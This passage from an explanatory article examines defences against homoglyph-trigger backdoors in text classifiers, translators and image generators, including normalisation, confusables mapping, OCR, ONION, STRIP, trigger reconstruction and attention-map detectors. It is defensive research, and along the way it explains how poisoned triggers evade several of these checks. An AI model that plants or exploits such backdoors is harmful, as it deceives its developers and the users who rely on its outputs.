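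NFKC also destroys information. It turns 2⁵ (32) into 25, and ℝ, the symbol for the real numbers, into an ordinary R. The Docs.rs documentation for *basic-text*, a text-processing library, cites advice from the web standards body W3C that programs should normalise only when necessary, and preferably only for internal use. Di Cristofaro's solution is to store the original spelling beside the normalised one. This would also help investigators, because the altered characters are the best evidence of which examples an attacker planted.

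### Rewriting letters with the confusables data

A cleaning program can use Unicode's list of confusables, which groups characters by appearance, to replace Cyrillic а with Latin a. But applying the list to every character would ruin much ordinary text. For example, the Russian word сор, meaning "litter", would become the English word "cop". It would also alter English words, as the skeleton of "modern" showed.

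A more careful program changes a letter only when its neighbours belong to another script:

1. It splits the text into words and looks up the script of each letter.
2. If a word mixes scripts, it finds the script that most of the letters belong to.
3. It replaces each remaining letter with its look-alike from that script, if the list has one.

Replacing look-alikes only in words that mix scripts restores "hаve" with a Cyrillic а and leaves the Russian word сор alone. But it misses a Cyrillic а used as the English article "a", because a one-letter word cannot mix scripts. A program could check the whole sentence instead, but а is also a common Russian word, so the program would have to distinguish a trigger from quoted Russian.

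Formulas are harder to normalise. In physics, ρV is density times volume, which gives a mass, while pV is pressure times volume. The list pairs Greek ρ with Latin p, so a program that converted mixed scripts to Latin would change ρV into pV. The resulting formula would look normal, and a model trained on it would learn incorrect physics.

Defenders can adapt the list of look-alike characters to their own text. The Unicode Consortium's rules let developers add or remove mappings and still claim that their program follows the standard, if they document the changes precisely. Someone cleaning physics papers might drop the mapping from ρ to p and accept that an attacker could then use ρ as a trigger.

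### Flagging scripts and misspellings

A program can flag a suspicious word and let someone decide what to do, instead of rewriting it. Mixed-script words are easy to find without a list of look-alikes. *Rickrolling the Artist* suggests an even simpler check that scans prompts for non-Latin characters. According to the paper, this should catch look-alikes but miss other triggers, such as emoji and acronyms.

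Flagging mixed-script words is most useful where innocent mixtures are rare. Suppose an English training set has ten million documents, one in a thousand contains a mixed-script word for an innocent reason, and an attacker has added 250 poisoned documents that also contain one. The program flags about 10,250 documents, of which only 2.4 per cent are poisoned. Reading them all would take a long time, but discarding them would remove only about a thousandth of the data.

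However, a disproportionate share of the discarded thousandth would come from physics and mathematics, where λf and Δt are normal. The program would also discard Russian documents containing terms such as "PDF-файл" ("PDF file") if it treated each term as one word. A developer who wants a model to be good at these subjects or languages would have to discard fewer of these documents.

A spelling checker catches triggers that a script check misses. For example, "Phôto" contains only Latin letters, but it is not in an English dictionary. A spelling checker would also catch the altered words that Li and colleagues used, though they point out that checking takes time and may delete characters that someone used intentionally in a formula. The checker also needs a dictionary for every language in the text, and it will flag many names and technical terms.

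Correcting a flagged word is less reliable than finding it. If one letter of "museum" is Cyrillic, the other five still identify the word. But Li and colleagues' trigger, in the front position, can replace all three letters of "The", which leaves no correct letters for a checker that has no data on look-alikes.

### Reading the text as a picture

Look-alikes deceive people because people read glyphs. A program can also read glyphs, by drawing the text in a font and passing the picture to optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of writing back into characters. If the font draws Cyrillic а and Latin a with exactly the same pixels, the OCR program cannot tell them apart. It will normally choose the Latin letter in an English word, which removes the trigger.

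Some language models take images as input and need no OCR. PIXEL, a model from 2022, receives text as small image squares instead of tokens. For such a model, the first and third premises conflict. If the look-alike is identical to the ordinary letter in the model's font, a reader of that font cannot notice it, but the model also receives the same input for both characters, so it cannot learn to react to the look-alike.

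When a model reads text as images, a substituted character may look identical to the original in a reviewer's spreadsheet but differ by a few pixels in the model's input, if the two use different fonts. The risk is higher for letters missing from the model's font, because the software takes them from another font. A defender can check for this in advance by drawing each pair of characters as they would appear in the model's input and comparing the pixels.

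Drawing text therefore protects best against the triggers that are hardest to see, the opposite of NFKC. The following table compares the methods on four triggers, with entries inferred from how the methods work.

| Trigger | NFKC | Confusables list, applied to mixed-script words | Mixed-script flag | Drawing, if the font has identical glyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hаve, with Cyrillic а | Survives | Removed | Flagged | Removed |
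| Cyrillic а as a word by itself | Survives | Survives | Missed | Removed |
| 𝑼𝔫𝚏ortunately | Removed | Survives | Missed | Still visible |
| phôto | Survives | Survives | Missed | Still visible |

The confusables list includes the mathematical letters, but they belong to no specific script, so a check for mixed scripts does not flag a word that contains them. Running NFKC first fixes this. A visible trigger can still reach a model that processes images, but a person may also notice it.

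The methods also do different kinds of damage to honest text:

| Method | Russian | Greek | Mathematics | Text in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC | Leaves the letters alone | Merges variants such as ϑ and θ | Changes 2⁵ to 25 | Removes differences in width between Japanese characters |
| Confusables list, every character | Changes сор to "cop" | Changes ρ to p | Changes ρV to pV | Damages every script that resembles Latin |
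| Confusables list, mixed-script words only | Leaves purely Russian words alone | Leaves purely Greek words alone | May still change ρV to pV | May damage compounds such as "PDF-файл" |
| Mixed-script flag | Flags some compounds | Flags words with Latin prefixes | Flags λf and Δt | Flags most where writers mix scripts |
| Spelling checker | Needs a Russian dictionary | Needs a Greek dictionary | Flags most formulas | Needs to identify the language first |
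| Drawing and OCR | May confuse сор with "cop" | May confuse ρ with p | May lose small raised digits | Needs OCR for every script |

OCR also introduces mistakes. A program that reads 99.9 per cent of characters correctly still makes about one error per thousand characters, or several on a long web page. That may be tolerable for a comment filter, where the text is short and the label seldom depends on one letter, but it's a serious drawback when cleaning billions of words in which look-alikes are rare.

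### Cleaning before training and cleaning at use

Even a method that removes the trigger completely only helps if it runs at the right point. The result depends on whether the attacker poisoned the data or tampered with the model:

| | Cleaning only the training text | Cleaning only the live input |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned data** | The model does not learn the trigger | The model has a backdoor, but the trigger cannot reach it |
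| **Tampered model** | The backdoor remains and works | The backdoor remains, but the trigger cannot reach it |

Li and colleagues altered 87 toxic comments and labelled them harmless. If a program restores the ordinary letters before training, the comments keep their wrong labels, but nothing sets them apart from other toxic comments. They are then ordinary labelling errors in about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 14,600 toxic comments, and the correctly labelled ones outweigh them.

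Translation works the same way. At the lowest poisoning rate, one sentence pair in 2,000 had the attacker's French sentence about the election. Without the trigger, the model cannot predict which translations should contain that sentence. It can learn only that a translation is very unlikely to begin with it, and translation models normally choose likely beginnings.

This protection covers only the look-alikes on the cleaning program's list. The program misses the same characters every time, so an attacker who knows the program can put one of them in every example. A program that removes 90 per cent of look-alikes may therefore catch none of the attacker's examples. If the same program cleans the live input, the attacker's character will survive there too.

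If a developer cleans text only when the model is in use, the model still learns the backdoor from the poisoned training data. A user who types the trigger gets a normal answer because the program changes the trigger before tokenization. But the trigger works again if the developer releases the model, or a colleague connects it to another application, without the cleaning step. In a system that answers questions from documents, the program has to clean the documents as well as the question.

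The model may also have learned a broader trigger than cleaning removes. If a BERT filter reacts to the [UNK] token, replacing Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters does not stop an unsupported emoji from producing the same token and activating the backdoor.

If the victim downloads a model that already has a backdoor, cleaning the victim's own training text cannot remove the backdoor, because the model learned it from someone else's data. If the victim then uses the model without further training, as people usually do with text encoders, the cleaned text never reaches the model.

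If the victim trains the model further, thoroughly cleaning the training examples may even help the backdoor survive. The examples then contain no look-alikes, so the model gets no direct correction for how it behaves when one appears. Correctly labelled examples that contain look-alikes would oppose the backdoor much more directly, as the counterexamples did with Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor.

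If an attacker has tampered with the model itself, cleaning the input text at use keeps the look-alike from reaching the model, just as it does with poisoned data. But the victim's own software has to do the cleaning, because a downloaded model often comes with its tokenizer and sometimes with program code, and an attacker who altered the model could also switch off any normalisation in those files. The attacker can also choose a trigger that text cleaning does not affect, such as an ordinary name or a sentence structure.

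It makes sense for a developer who trains on outside text to clean both the training text and the live input with the same program, which also prevents accidental differences between the two. Someone who downloads a finished model can clean only the live input, and any further assurance has to come from testing the model.

### Why Li and colleagues' own check needs to know the attack

Li and colleagues propose a test for backdoors. The defender takes enough samples, for example 1,000, puts triggers into a small proportion of them and measures the share of unexpected outputs. If the share exceeds a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor.

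To use the check, the defender needs to know whether the attack uses look-alikes or fluent generated sentences, because that determines what to put into the samples. If the trigger is a generated sentence, adding Cyrillic letters will not activate the backdoor, and the model will appear clean.

Knowing the type may not be enough, because the trigger's position can also matter. Li and colleagues' translation model, for example, learned a trigger at the start of sentences and hardly ever reacted to it at the end. A defender who tested only the end would get a result far below either threshold.

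The thresholds are also too high to catch some of the attacks they are meant to find. Suppose a defender guesses the exact length and position of the trigger and measures the success rates that Li and colleagues report for their fifteen toxic-comment classifiers. With a threshold of 0.95, the defender would identify only eight of the fifteen as backdoored, and with a threshold of 0.90, twelve. Both thresholds would miss a classifier that lets through 85.59 per cent of triggered toxic comments, which is plainly a useful backdoor.

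A lower threshold might also flag clean models, since Tao and colleagues found words that work like triggers in classifiers nobody had poisoned. The defender would therefore have to run the same samples through a clean model for comparison. The measured success rate is also less precise when fewer samples contain the trigger. If only 50 of the 1,000 do, and the true rate is 95 per cent, the measured rate will typically vary by about three percentage points.

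The check is easier for a BERT model that reacts to [UNK], because the defender need not find the attacker's exact characters. For a byte-level model that reacts to one code point, the defender might have to try every character in the confusables list. Testing 6,565 entries on 1,000 samples each would take about 6.6 million runs for a single position in the text. This is feasible for a small classifier but would take a lot of compute for a large model.

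### Removing odd words and disturbing the input

General backdoor defences are meant to work regardless of the type of trigger. There is little evidence of how well they work against look-alikes, so they have to be judged largely by their mechanisms. Li and colleagues list many detection methods from image recognition and say that their effectiveness on modern language systems remains to be explored. *Rickrolling the Artist* likewise leaves open whether defences for text classifiers would work on image generators.

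ONION, a defence from 2021, looks for words that do not fit. It uses a language model, normally GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity of a text with and without each word:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

A high score $s_i$ means that the text becomes much easier to predict without word $i$, and ONION deletes words whose scores exceed a threshold. Suppose "The museum оpens at nine", with a Cyrillic о in "оpens", has a perplexity of 400. If removing "оpens" lowers it to 150 and removing "museum" instead lowers it to 380, the scores are 250 and 20. ONION would delete "оpens" and pass "The museum at nine" to the model.

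The method was designed for inserted words such as "cf", but it should often catch look-alikes too, because they break a common word into rare tokens. Unlike a script check, it could also catch "phôto" or a word in mathematical letters. However, deleting a look-alike removes a word that the writer needed, while deleting "cf" restores the original sentence. The method may also delete foreign names and formulas. A text of 20 words needs 21 perplexity calculations, which take far more computation than looking up code points. The method works less well if several words contain the trigger, since deleting one leaves the others.

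STRIP disturbs the input and observes whether the answer changes. It was developed for images, where it blends a suspect picture with many clean ones. A version for text can replace some of the words with words from other texts. The answer to a normal input should vary as its content changes, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's answer. STRIP measures the variation by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

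Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $k$. If a filter rates an altered copy harmless with 99 per cent confidence, the entropy is 0.08. If its probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, the entropy is 0.97. A low average entropy over many altered copies is suspicious.

This method can miss a look-alike trigger in a single word. If each copy replaces half the words at random, the trigger is missing from about half the copies, and the answer varies as it would for a normal text. Replacing fewer words keeps the trigger in more copies, but also keeps more of the normal content. Low entropy is also not unusual in a comment filter, which may be confident that a friendly comment is harmless whatever words replace its own. A translation system has no fixed list of answers, so the defender would have to look for a sentence that keeps reappearing in the output.

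Another approach is to examine a model's internal representations. Li and colleagues plotted those of their comment filter using a technique meant to detect other attacks. They doubt it would work as a defence, because it requires knowledge of the trigger, which a defender would not have.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Some tools search for the trigger itself. They need access to a model's parameters and a target answer, and they look for a short piece of text that pushes many inputs towards that answer. English BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows about 27 trillion three-token triggers, which is too many for the tools to try them all.

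Tao and colleagues describe how two such tools, PICCOLO and DBS, get around this. For each place in the trigger, the tool starts with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the vocabulary:

$$v = \sum_{j} m_j\, V_j, \qquad 0 \le m_j \le 1$$

$V_j$ is the vector of piece $j$ and $m_j$ is its weight. Because small changes in the weights cause small changes in the answer, the tool can calculate how to adjust the weights to bring the model closer to the target. It does this step by step, pushing them towards values where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, which corresponds to an actual piece of the vocabulary.

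Defenders can use these tools without knowing that the trigger was a look-alike. In a BERT model, [UNK] has its own vector, so a search that includes [UNK] could find it directly. The defender would then know how the backdoor works, though not which characters the attacker used. If the trigger is a Cyrillic letter with its own token, the search could find that token, which identifies the letter. A search limited to ordinary English words would miss both tokens.

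A search can find a working trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. Using only 40 film reviews, PICCOLO found a single word that misled a clean classifier on 84.78 per cent of test reviews. Four words misled several other clean classifiers more than 94 per cent of the time. The content of a trigger therefore matters as well as its success rate. "Tomatoes" could plausibly be an accidental trigger in a classifier of film reviews, but a Cyrillic letter in an English-only classifier would be much harder to explain as an accident.

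These searches suit classifiers with only a few possible answers. Someone attacking a translation system can choose any sentence as the output, and a defender who does not know that sentence has no target to give the tool.

Once a defender has a working trigger, they can remove its effect by retraining the model on texts that contain the trigger but have correct labels. Tao and colleagues report that hardening models in this way removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent, though much of their work concerns image classifiers.

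### Detecting backdoors in image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model offers more to inspect than a classifier does, because it links parts of the picture to parts of the prompt. For each token, the model has a map of how strongly that token influences each area of the picture. In the prompt "A dog on a sofa", the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog appears.

T2IShield, a detector from 2024, measures how similar these maps are and flags a prompt when they are unusually alike. This happens when a trigger replaces the whole description, because the original words no longer correspond to separate objects. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tracks how the maps change as the model turns noise into a picture.

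Neither method depends on foreign characters, so both can in principle detect other kinds of trigger. They should work best on backdoors that replace the whole prompt. If the trigger only turns a picture black and white, the dog and the sofa stay in place and their maps may look normal. The detector also has to run at least part of the image generation for each prompt, whereas finding a Cyrillic о takes almost no computation.

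*Rickrolling the Artist* mentions a defence that acts on the output instead. A backdoor in the encoder cannot make the diffusion model draw something it has never learned to draw. Developers could therefore limit the harm by filtering violent or sexual pictures out of the training data, although the backdoor would remain. According to the paper, filtering large collections without human supervision is difficult.

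The "homoglyph unlearning" of Struppek and colleagues, which trains an encoder to ignore chosen look-alikes, might remove a look-alike backdoor. It might work even without a clean copy of the encoder, because a backdoored encoder still handles prompts in ordinary letters correctly and can supply the right embeddings. The defender would have to include the attacker's character among the chosen look-alikes and test whether other triggers still worked.
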